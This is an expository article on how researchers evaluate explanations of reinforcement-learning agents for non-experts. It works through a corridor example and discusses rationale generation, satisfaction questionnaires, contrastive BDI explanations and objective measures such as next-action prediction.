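# How non-experts evaluate explanations of what autonomous agents do

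## Agents, explanations and the people asked to judge them

An autonomous agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in sequence to reach a goal. Such programs play video games, steer simulated cars and direct robots. Many learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The trained program is often a large neural network, and nobody can tell why it chose an action by reading its millions of numbers. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to explain why an agent acts as it does.

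Many explanations of what autonomous agents do are meant for people with no training in AI, such as a passenger in a self-driving car or a worker who shares a floor with a robot, and researchers often test them on such people. Participants watch an agent, read or view an explanation, and then rate the explanation or answer questions about the agent. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the results. Some think the right test of an explanation is how people perceive it, while others want to know what people can do with it. A third group holds that human judges cannot establish whether an after-the-fact explanation is true, so researchers have to check that by other means.

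### One move in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot moves along a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A key lies in square 1, mud covers square 4 and a locked door fills square 5. The robot starts in square 3 and must move left or right at every turn. It picks up the key by entering square 1, and the episode ends when it passes through the door with the key.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the square the robot occupies and whether it holds the key. The robot has two actions, left and right. The reward function is the scoring rule, and the agent learns to maximise its score over time. In this corridor, the robot loses 1 point for each move and 2 more each time it enters the mud, and it earns 10 for passing through the door. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The best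 policy for the corridor is to go left without the key and right with it.

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following its policy afterwards. If the robot starts by going left, it reaches the key in two moves and the door in four more. It loses 6 points for moves and 2 for mud and gains 10, so the Q-value of left is 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. If it starts by going right, it steps into the mud, turns round, walks to the key and crosses the mud again on the way back. That takes eight moves and two muddy steps, so the Q-value of right is 10 − 8 − 4 = −2, and the robot goes left because that action has the higher Q-value.

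Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the state, a the action, r₀ the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards that follow. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces how much later rewards count. The corridor sums use γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the 10 points for reaching the door on the sixth move would count for 5.9 at the start.

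An untrained agent has none of these figures. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2026) sets out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent corrects an estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The new state is s′, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot's estimate for moving left from square 3 is 0, α is 0.5, and its estimate for the best action in square 2 is 3. Moving left gives a reward of −1, so the new target is −1 + 3 = 2, and the estimate rises halfway, to 1. The next time the robot makes this move, the estimate rises to 1.5. A table can hold every such number for a corridor. A video game has far too many states for a table, so developers train a neural network to approximate the values, and people can no longer read them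 as they could in a table.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a label

Someone who sees only the robot's first move sees it walk away from the door to square 2, which contains nothing of value. The move makes sense only because of a key one square further on and a door that the robot will reach five moves later. Qing and colleagues give the everyday example of a driver who is baffled when a navigation system leaves the usual route, without explanation, to avoid congestion.

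A program that labels photographs poses a simpler problem than an agent does. A person can see the whole input, the label is immediately right or wrong, and an explanation can point to the part of the picture that influenced the label. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that reinforcement learning has no comparable set of correct actions, and that training optimises the reward accumulated over an episode rather than directly optimising the next action.

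Long sequences of actions are also hard to explain. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) note in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Someone given an explanation of each action would have hundreds to read and might still miss the larger plan. The question "What is it doing?" also has several correct answers at any moment, such as moving left, fetching the key or getting through the door. Researchers can verify the immediate action by running the policy, and they know the overall goal because they wrote the reward function. For the stages in between, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" sub-goal, and they suggest that researchers may have to label these stages by hand.

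Few works explain sequences of an agent's actions. Saulières sorted the field by what each method explains and found 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences. He suspects that researchers carried over a habit from work on classifiers, where the natural things to explain are one decision or the entire model.

### Six accounts of the same move

For an agent that takes in the corridor as an image, a saliency map overlays a heat map on that image to mark the regions that most influenced the agent's choice. One technique, which Greydanus and colleagues applied to Atari games, blurs a patch of the image and measures how much the policy's output changes. If blurring the key weakens the robot's tendency to go left, the map highlights the key. Viewers must still supply their own reason why the key mattered, and their reasons may differ. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey,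 Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used such maps and found that the explanations they drew were often subjective and impossible to falsify.

Reward bars break a Q-value into the kinds of reward that make it up. Formally, the designer splits the reward function into parts, one for each type c, and the Q-value splits in the same way: Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). For the robot's first move the bars would show these figures:

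| First move | Door | Moves | Mud | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +10 | −6 | −2 | 2 |
| Right | +10 | −8 | −4 | −2 |

The chart shows a viewer that both choices eventually lead through the door and that going left loses less reward. It has no bar for the key, because the key earns no reward of its own, so it leaves out the fact that would clear up the viewer's confusion.

A policy summary is a short selection of clips from the agent's behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir, ranks states by importance, which Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write as the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

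I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The robot's starting state scores 2 − (−2) = 4. The last step, from square 4 with the key in hand, also scores 4, and no other state on the route scores above 2. A two-clip summary would therefore show the robot turning away from the door and, later, walking through it. HIGHLIGHTS also includes the moments before and after each important state, so its summary would probably show the key too.

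A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the decision. If the robot had already held the key in square 3, moving right would have been worth 6 and moving left 4, so it would have gone right. For agents that play games from images, some researchers train a network to draw the altered scene, with mixed results. Saulières reproduces one picture that was meant to show when an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man would turn left, but the Ms. Pac-Man character is missing from it.

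A decision tree arranges the policy as a series of questions. The tree for the corridor needs only one question, which is whether the robot holds the key. The robot goes right if it does and left if it doesn't.

A rationale is an explanation in everyday language, worded as a person might justify the same action, such as "The door is locked, so I'm going back for the key." Ehsan and colleagues automated rationales for the arcade game Frogger by collecting people's explanations of particular moves and training a model to generate similar ones. The rationale answers the onlooker's question better than the heat map or the bars. However, its wording reflects how people interpreted the situation, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the agent's Q-values.

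### Readable policies, faithful accounts and plausible ones

Developers can use a decision tree in two ways. They can train the tree itself to control the robot, so that anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy, which researchers call intrinsic interpretability. Or they can train a neural network to control the robot and then fit a tree that imitates it. The fitted tree is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced separately from the process that made the decision. Milani and colleagues stress that a reader of the fitted tree understands the approximation, not the original network, and that the tree may fail in situations absent from its training examples. Directly readable policies have drawbacks too. Simplifying a trained tree until people can follow it can lower the agent's performance, and some readable formats take newcomers a good deal of effort to understand.

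A post-hoc account is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the behaviour, and plausible if it convinces people. In the corridor example, an account could be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the key was in square 1 in every training episode. A network could then learn to move the robot left until it holds a key and right afterwards, without detecting where the key is. Its moves would be perfect in the familiar corridor, and the rationale about going back for the key would convince anyone watching, even though it was false. Only a new layout would reveal the error. With the key in square 4, the robot would move away from the key and push against the left-hand wall.

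Milani and colleagues warn against plausible but invalid explanations because they may raise trust in an agent without justifying it. An onlooker who has seen only the usual corridor cannot tell the two robots apart.

### How a study runs

Researchers often recruit participants through crowdsourcing websites such as Prolific. Towers and colleagues used it to find 100 native English speakers in North America and the UK with at least a secondary-school qualification, and paid each £5 for a survey that took a median of 14 minutes. Other researchers recruit locally. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) recruited through departmental mailing lists and social media groups and had 38 usable participants, 92% of whom rated their familiarity with video games at 6 out of 10 or higher. A "non-expert" in this field is a person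 without training in AI, who may still know the game very well.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a study of explanations from a planning system, 131 people trained before the main task by watching a 90-second video, working through a toy example and exploring the tool for ten minutes. The researchers kept only those who finished, made at least two attempts and opened the explanation interface at least once. Such filters remove careless respondents, but they also remove people who would ignore an explanation in real life, so the results describe users who are willing to look at one.

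In the test phase, researchers score what participants do, ask them what they think, or both. Scores are objective measures, and participants' own reports are subjective ones. Objective tasks include next-action prediction, in which participants say what the agent will do next, and goal identification, in which they say which of several goals it is pursuing. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man under different reward functions, one of which rewarded losing a life quickly. Each participant saw scenes from the game with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Subjective measures are usually rating scales. Towers and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident", then to rate how easy each kind of explanation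 made the task and how well they had understood it.

None of these figures means much without a comparison, because anyone who has watched the corridor robot once can predict its moves with or without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers therefore advise researchers to include a condition with no explanation, or with only a description of the agent's next action, to show how much people can work out on their own.

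Researchers can compare explanations between groups or within each person. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 non-experts among four treatments in a simple strategy game, including a control group and a group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars. This design prevents one explanation from affecting responses to another, but it needs many people. The 2026 study with experienced gamers had 14 participants in its control group, 14 who received text and 10 who received audio, and its researchers planned from the outset to detect only large effects. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition and serves as their own comparison. Towers and colleagues used this design for their four kinds of explanation. Its weakness is that people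 learn or tire as they go, so the team shuffled the order for each participant.

### Three levels of evaluation

Some evaluations need no participants, and others can use experts instead of laypeople. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed three levels of evaluation that the field still uses.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it for diagnosis and measure whether the explanations improve their work, such as by helping them catch more errors. As a demanding baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.

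Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to differ. Predicting an agent's next action is an example of the second task, and most experiments that show non-experts a game-playing agent are human-grounded. These experiments are cheaper than evaluations that use the real task, and they can draw on a much larger pool of people. How useful they are in practice depends on whether the simplified task preserves what matters in the real one, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem.

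Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal property, such as the sparseness of a model, as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the general type of model. They also allow it when a method is immature or when human experiments would be unethical.

### How often researchers ask anyone

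Most papers that propose a way to explain an agent report no user study. Towers and colleagues cite a count from a later edition of the survey by Milani and colleagues, in which 16 of 74 papers (22%) reported one. Saulières published a newer and larger count, with a cut-off in 2024, in which 55 of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (23%) included user tests. He drew part of his collection from the earlier survey, so the two counts overlap and cannot establish a trend, but nothing in them suggests that user studies were becoming more common.

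The reported share of papers with human evaluation is far smaller for explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) describes a search of 18,254 papers, of which 253 mentioned human studies or similar terms and 128 (0.7%) contained some form of human evaluation. The difference does not show that research on agents follows good practice. The search used keywords to find human studies in a huge pool, so it could miss any that used other words, whereas the surveys of reinforcement learning examined a few hundred selected papers.

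All these tallies also give every study equal weight, regardless of its size or design. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions, as an example of common practice, that Greydanus and colleagues showed their saliency videos of Atari games to 31 students at one university. In a count of papers with user studies, that study counts as much as the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which had four times as many participants and a control group.

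## The case for asking people how an explanation seems to them

Researchers who judge explanations by people's perceptions start with the person who receives the explanation. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, argue that the field's name leaves open the question "explainable to whom?", since an engineer and a passenger may need different explanations from a self-driving car. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, treat explanation as an interaction and not as a property of statements. How much a statement explains depends on what the listener knows and wants to do.

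That argument supports involving listeners in the evaluation, but testing what they can do would also involve them. The case for asking about their perceptions in particular is that these affect whether people accept a system. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) reason that people's perceptions of a system influence their trust in it, and that trust is crucial to whether they adopt it. A worker who finds a robot's explanations baffling may stop listening to them, so even accurate explanations would not help.

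Accurate explanations can baffle non-experts. Saying that a Q-learning agent chose an action because it had the highest Q-value is accurate, but it means nothing to someone who has never heard of Q-values. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed that machines could instead give the explanation a person would give after doing the same thing. They drew on how people explain themselves in conversation. People are not always conscious of why they acted, so when pressed for a reason they may make up a plausible one. Listeners accept such reasons and still learn something about the speaker.

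### Robots that gave reasons

The 2017 study used Frogger, a game in which the player steers a frog across a road and then over a river on floating logs. Twelve players on three continents recorded themselves thinking aloud as they played and matched their remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 pairs of action and explanation. From these, Ehsan and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produces a suitable sentence for any move, and trained a neural network on its output. On moves held back from training, the network produced the kind of sentence that the grammar prescribed between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. A program that always gave the most common kind would have been right at most about 20% of the time. A sentence counted as right if it was close to what a player would have said, whether or not it was true of the agent.

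Fifty-three people then imagined living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food from outside. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves and sometimes failed. One robot gave the network's rationales, another only announced each move, and the third displayed numerical values. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfying their statements were. The robot that gave rationales was ranked first most often, and the one that displayed numbers was ranked last most often. Every difference between the robots was statistically significant. One participant said that the top-ranked robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot", though another complained that it talked too much. The other two robots gave no reasons in words, so although the ranking is good evidence that people like to hear reasons, it is weak evidence that these particular reasons were good.

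### Sixty players and two fields of view

For the 2019 study, Ehsan and colleagues dropped the word "rationalization", which can suggest making excuses, and called their method rationale generation. They also dropped the grammar and collected far more natural speech. Sixty players supplied over 2,000 explained moves in sessions that averaged about 36 minutes. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the player's microphone, and software transcribed the explanation. Players could correct the text immediately or during a replay at the end. This tied each explanation to the position it described, and the researchers did not have to clean the data by hand.

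They trained a network of a type common in machine translation. Its input is a string of symbols representing the contents of the board, the frog's position and latest move, and the number of lives left. An encoder turns this string into a numerical summary, and a decoder turns the summary into a sentence, one word at a time. An attention mechanism lets the decoder give more weight to some parts of the input than to others.

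The team built two versions. The focused-view version receives only a seven-by-seven window around the frog, because a Q-learning agent had learnt to play well with a similarly limited window. The complete-view version receives everything on the screen. While training it, the researchers gave each square a 20% chance of being a dummy value, to discourage the network from relying on accidental patterns. For one move to the right, the focused-view version generated an explanation that mentioned cars to the left and in front. The complete-view explanation was that a more central position left more time to react to a car from either side.

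### Four statements about five moves

The team recruited 128 people online and split them into two equal groups. Everyone watched five short videos, each showing the frog making a single move. Two of the moves were up, and the other three were down, left and right. Together, the videos covered the road, the river and a transition point. In an earlier trial run with 12 people, participants tired noticeably if they had to judge more than five videos.

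Participants saw three rationales for each move. The network generated one, using its narrow version for the first group and its whole-board version for the second. Another was chosen at random from the players' explanations. The third was the players' explanation that three researchers unanimously judged the best for that move. Participants rated each rationale on four statements, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and had to explain their ratings in writing. Each person gave 60 ratings in total, and the task took about 49 minutes on average.

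| Criterion | Statement | Main inspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "This rationale makes me confident in the character's ability to perform its task." | How well users expect a technology or robot to perform |
| Human-likeness | "This rationale looks like it was made by a human." | Sociability and human resemblance in research on robot acceptance |
| Adequate justification | "This rationale adequately justifies the action taken." | Quality of a system's output |
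| Understandability | "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." | How easy users think a technology is to use |

Most of these criteria come from technology-acceptance models, which information systems researchers developed to explain why people take up new technology. The best known dates from 1989 and is based on how useful and easy to use people believe a technology to be. Ehsan and colleagues adapted these ideas because no established model covered explainable agents, and they refined their list through trial runs and interviews. Acceptance models are a suitable source for a theory about acceptance, but using them also meant that participants reported their impressions on every item, including the one about understanding, and no item tested whether they had understood anything.

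Rationales from both versions of the network scored higher than the random rationales on all four criteria, by an estimated 1.90 points on the five-point scale. The best human rationales scored higher still, and the whole-board rationales scored closer to them than the narrow ones did.

The team acknowledges that the random rationales were easy to beat. A remark about jumping between logs makes little sense while the frog is in traffic, so a rationale can score higher just by fitting the scene. The ratings also depended on what else participants were reading. Human rationales scored lower beside whole-board rationales than beside narrow ones, probably because people rated the three options relative to one another. Scores from this study therefore cannot be compared with scores from studies that used different alternatives.

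### The reasons behind the ratings

The written comments show what people considered when they chose a number. Ehsan and colleagues grouped the comments by theme and identified five considerations. Contextual accuracy is whether a rationale correctly describes the relevant events on the screen. Intelligibility is whether it is coherent and mostly free of errors. Awareness is whether it shows an understanding of the game's rules. Relatability is whether it justifies the move in a way that feels familiar. Strategic detail is whether it shows foresight and planning.

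Participants gave these considerations different weight for different criteria. Their confidence rose when a rationale showed signs of planning and awareness, and fell when it stated the obvious or mentioned an object that was not there. For adequate justification, they looked at whether the rationale fitted the scene and showed awareness of the surroundings. They were divided on human-likeness because they had different ideas of what humans are like. One participant took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while another thought a computer could not know enough to write an error-free rationale. Some associated planning with people and others with machines.

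How understandable people found an explanation depended on its contextual accuracy and relatability. They checked its accuracy against the video. They judged its relatability by comparing it with their own thinking; one participant's test was, in effect, whether they would have given the same reasons for the move. That comparison is a sensible way to judge another person's reasons but a doubtful way to judge a machine's.

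In a second study, 65 new participants saw the two versions side by side. When asked which style gave them more confidence in the agent's ability to do its task, 48 chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the narrow one. They then imagined a companion robot. If it had just made a mistake, 46 wanted whole-board rationales and 17 wanted narrow ones. If it had done something unexpected but not wrong, 45 wanted whole-board rationales and 18 wanted narrow ones. All three majorities were statistically significant.

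Participants did not know how the versions worked, yet they described the difference much as the designers had intended. One said that the whole-board rationales took into account "the entire picture". Many valued the extra detail enough to forgive clumsy grammar. Some of the minority reasonably thought that looking at one step at a time would make a fault easier to find.

### Moves that no agent chose

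The main objection to both studies is that the ratings could not show whether a rationale accurately described an agent, because human players had made the moves in the videos. The researchers generated the rationales by feeding those moves into the network. Participants answered questions about "the agent" and "the character", but the frog they watched had no policy for a rationale to describe.

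Showing a trained agent's moves instead would not have solved the problem, because the network receives no information about the policy's internal workings. It would give the same rationale for both corridor robots, the one looking for the key and the one merely trained to go left first.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process" of an agent, and that rationales give up an accurate view of that process in return for speed and accessibility. They recommend supplementing rationales with other methods when someone needs a deeper or more technical explanation. They ran the two studies to show that a network can write rationales that people find plausible and to learn what people want from them, and the evidence on both points is sound.

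The participants, however, wanted more than plausibility. One preferred the whole-board version after a failure because it would help to "fix a problem within that reasoning", and another hoped to catch the agent's mistakes before it made them. Both uses require the rationale to describe the agent's actual reasoning. Ehsan and Riedl add that the narrow version accurately reflects the information a Frogger agent considers, whereas the whole-board version can draw on information the agent ignores. People still had more confidence in the whole-board version, by 48 to 15, even though it is less closely connected to the agent.

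Newer systems can tie the wording to the agent's behaviour more closely. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) fitted a decision tree to agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task, then had a large language model put the relevant branch for each action into plain English. Forty people made 1,106 comparisons. They found these explanations more helpful than a template version of the same branch, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to them. The team also gave the language model examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the branch, and half of the resulting explanations contained an invented fact or piece of reasoning. Participants had access to the agent's later moves but liked these explanations no less than the ones without inventions, so they either missed the errors or did not mind them.

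### A questionnaire for satisfaction

Ehsan and colleagues wrote their own four statements, which makes their results hard to compare with anyone else's. Hoffman and colleagues had proposed a questionnaire for general use, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, and measure it after users have worked with the system and received its explanations. A separate yes-or-no checklist lets researchers who did not build the system judge whether an explanation looks good in the abstract.

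The scale has eight statements, each with five possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Users say whether they understand from the explanation how the system works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete enough. They also say whether it shows them how to use the system, serves their goals, shows how accurate the system is and lets them judge when to trust the system.

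To validate the scale, the researchers showed a nine-item draft to 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers and asked which items were essential. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details that many found confusing. The answers were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of how closely a questionnaire's items agree) of 0.86. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00.

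That is weak evidence for an instrument meant for users of all kinds. The people who approved the items were mostly computer scientists, engineers and research managers, and the eight volunteers were students and junior researchers at one institute. None of the test explanations concerned a learning agent. The difference in scores was large but not quite statistically significant by the usual threshold. The average score of 42.75 suggests that the volunteers used the nine-item draft, because eight five-point items can total at most 40.

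*Measures for explainable AI* (2023) presents a revised version of the questionnaire that omits the item on trust, and warns that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is flawed. The original is still in use, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a study that gave all eight items to every participant. Some researchers combine ratings with objective measures. For example, participants in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also answered prediction questions.

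### Chances of success in place of Q-values

Frogger rationales are easy to follow but have no link to the agent's values. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tried to keep that link and change only the language. Their participants saw a robot before and after an action in four settings. These were a grid-shaped island, a set of simulated rooms, a table of objects to sort, and a real room with a small humanoid robot. The robot then explained its action in one of two ways. For example, it said that it had moved right either because the action had a Q-value of 0.621 or because the action gave it an 89.7% probability of reaching the table.

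The researchers have several ways to obtain the percentage. One of them calculates it from the Q-value:

P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here R is the total reward for finishing the task. With R = 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives ½ × (−0.207) + 1 = 0.897, which matches the percentage in the example. So the two statements can carry the same information in different units.

The researchers analysed responses from 183 of the 228 participants, excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Participants rated the usefulness of eight explanations from 0 to 10. The 84 who rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 2 or lower out of 10 gave the Q-value explanations an average of 1.94 and the probability explanations 7.56. They also gave somewhat higher ratings to explanations that compared the chosen action with an alternative. For the probability explanations, the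 averages were 7.88 with a comparison and 7.25 without. Participants with more expertise saw far less difference in usefulness between Q-values and probabilities.

This is the best evidence here that non-experts need accounts in their own terms. The researchers tested only whether average ratings differed from the midpoint of the scale, not whether the two kinds of explanation differed from each other. Still, the gap between the two was more than five points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to dismiss. The ratings cannot establish whether the percentages were right. The formula rescales a Q-value and does not count how often the robot succeeds, so 89.7% need not mean that the robot reaches the table nine times in ten, and a participant who saw a single move could not check whether it did.

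### Explanations taken from the agent's own goals

Belief-desire-intention agents do not learn from rewards. Programmers give them explicit goals, alternative plans for reaching those goals and conditions for choosing each plan. Software can read an explanation directly from this structure, so the explanation refers to the factors that decided the action. The objection to the Frogger studies therefore largely does not apply to these agents, and researchers can ask people which of several true explanations they prefer.

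Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, described an imaginary phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for its owner, who usually walks or cycles home. Participants read five explanations that used different combinations of beliefs (no bicycle was available), desires (to let the owner catch the bus) and valuings, which are statements of what the agent preferred and why (the bus was quicker, and the assistant believed that speed mattered most to the owner). One explanation also included a link, which stated that buying a ticket was necessary for taking the bus. Participants rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each explanation was on seven-point scales, then ranked all five. "Believable" meant that they could imagine a human giving the answer, which is close to Ehsan and colleagues' criterion of human-likeness.

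People most preferred the explanation that combined beliefs and valuings. Including a valuing made the odds that people would prefer an explanation about 11 times as high, while including a belief slightly more than doubled the odds and including a desire raised them by 72%. Including a link lowered the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have objected to its length. Developers could use these results to decide which of several true facts to mention first.

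In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether people prefer an explanation that addresses only the alternative they had in mind. Suppose an office robot takes its own staff card on the way to the kitchen for coffee. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" lists six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. If the question is why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two factors, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

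Winikoff analysed 104 of 161 responses, after excluding people who had failed attention checks or given inconsistent answers about trust. The participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and another none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions side by side.

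People favoured the contrastive version in the first two scenarios and the full version in the next two, and had no significant preference in the last two. In the third scenario, the contrastive version explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that few participants had thought of tossing it, so the explanation answered a question they did not have. Quality ratings, which used items from Hoffman and colleagues, did not differ significantly between the two versions in any scenario. But trust was half a point higher on a five-point scale among people who had received contrastive explanations.

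Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none. In the third and fourth scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Yet participants preferred the full explanation in those two scenarios when they saw both kinds. A researcher who had asked only about preference would have recommended the full explanation, but might have recommended none after asking only about confidence.

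Winikoff treats the loss of confidence as a drawback because the systems were trustworthy, and suggests that the full explanations were too long or complex. With a less reliable system, the same loss could be a benefit. Although Ehsan and Riedl are interested in perception, they question whether explanations should always nudge people towards acceptance. They discuss hospital software that sets the order in which radiologists examine cases, where an explanation that prompts reasonable doubt could stop an emergency patient from waiting too long. They leave open how to evaluate such an explanation. It would score low on a confidence scale like the one in the Frogger study, because it is meant to raise doubt.

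## The case for testing what people can do with an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to judge explanations of agents by what people do with them. For the hospital explanation that Ehsan and Riedl describe, researchers could count how often an urgent case reached a radiologist in time. Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings record users' opinions, and that an explanation people like may still fail at the job its designers intended. Ratings may also depend on how a question is worded and who answers it, so another team may struggle to reproduce a result.

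Their standard is actionability, which they define as "the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour". Taken literally, this definition is too broad, since it includes explanations that persuade people to trust a faulty robot. Most of their proposed measures are stricter because each has either a right answer or a score that everyone wants to raise.

Other researchers use the word more broadly. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply it to all research that explains neural networks, and ask whether the findings change people's decisions. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and catalogued 60 actions that people might take in response to a system. Some are "mental state actions", such as trusting the system more, which a rating scale could capture.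 *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire, but its participants considered only hypothetical scenarios. Their ratings therefore measure perceived actionability, whereas Gyevnar and Towers want to observe the behaviour itself.

A chess experiment supports them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had online workers solve practice puzzles based on two tactics, the fork and the pin. After a wrong move, the software recommended the best one. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but give no new information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The remaining group received useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help, and the researchers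 scored each attempt by this formula:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

The group with useful explanations averaged 0.129, the score for a faultless two-move solution in 30 seconds. The placebic group averaged 0.102, equivalent to the same solution in 48 seconds, and the group without explanations averaged 0.110. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much they thought the agent's messages explained, so a survey alone would have missed the benefit. The evidence is modest, because only the difference in scores between the useful and placebic groups was significant, and the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

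### Predicting the next move

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their measures with an imaginary game on a grid of land and water. Farmers till the soil, fetch water and harvest crops. Soldiers protect the farmers, and skeletons try to kill everyone. A trained agent controls one soldier, and the map has only one farmer.

In next-action prediction, a participant studies explanations of the soldier's behaviour, such as pictures of its Q-values in various situations. The participant then sees a new situation and predicts whether the soldier will go north, south, east or west, or attack. In the example, it goes north to protect the farmer from a skeleton.

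Formally, the agent has a policy π, and the participant sees a state s and an explanation E. If h(s, E) is the action the participant chooses, the answer is correct when h(s, E) = π(s). Over n test states:

accuracy = (number of states in which h(s, E) = π(s)) / n

This measure is useful mainly because researchers can check any answer by running the policy. They can also ask participants for the next several actions, or for the action the agent ranks lowest. The measure is harder to use when the agent's actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because researchers then have to offer a shortlist.

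Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, ran such a test with 120 people and an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants first learnt to recognise the agent's actions, then watched five 15-second clips. Everyone except the group without explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four clips showed behaviour that the explanations had covered, but with different details. The other four showed new behaviour that participants could work out by combining explanations.

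A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16, the same as someone who got half the predictions right and half wrong. The group without explanations averaged 8.53, so its score could reflect either some knowledge or frequent "I don't know" answers. The researchers also rescored the test with no points for "I don't know", and the advantage of their main explanations remained significant.

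### Why the comparison group matters

People can also score well by noticing a habit, so a study needs a comparison group that sees no explanations. Suppose the soldier goes north in 70 of 100 test states. A participant who always answers "north" scores 70% without understanding why the soldier goes north. If the group with explanations averages 74% and people who have only watched the soldier average 71%, the explanations have added three correct answers in a hundred. Comparing the 74% only with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five actions would make the explanations seem much more helpful than they were.

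Researchers could instead choose 20 test states for each action, which would cut the score for always answering "north" to 20%. But the test would then no longer reflect the situations the soldier usually meets.

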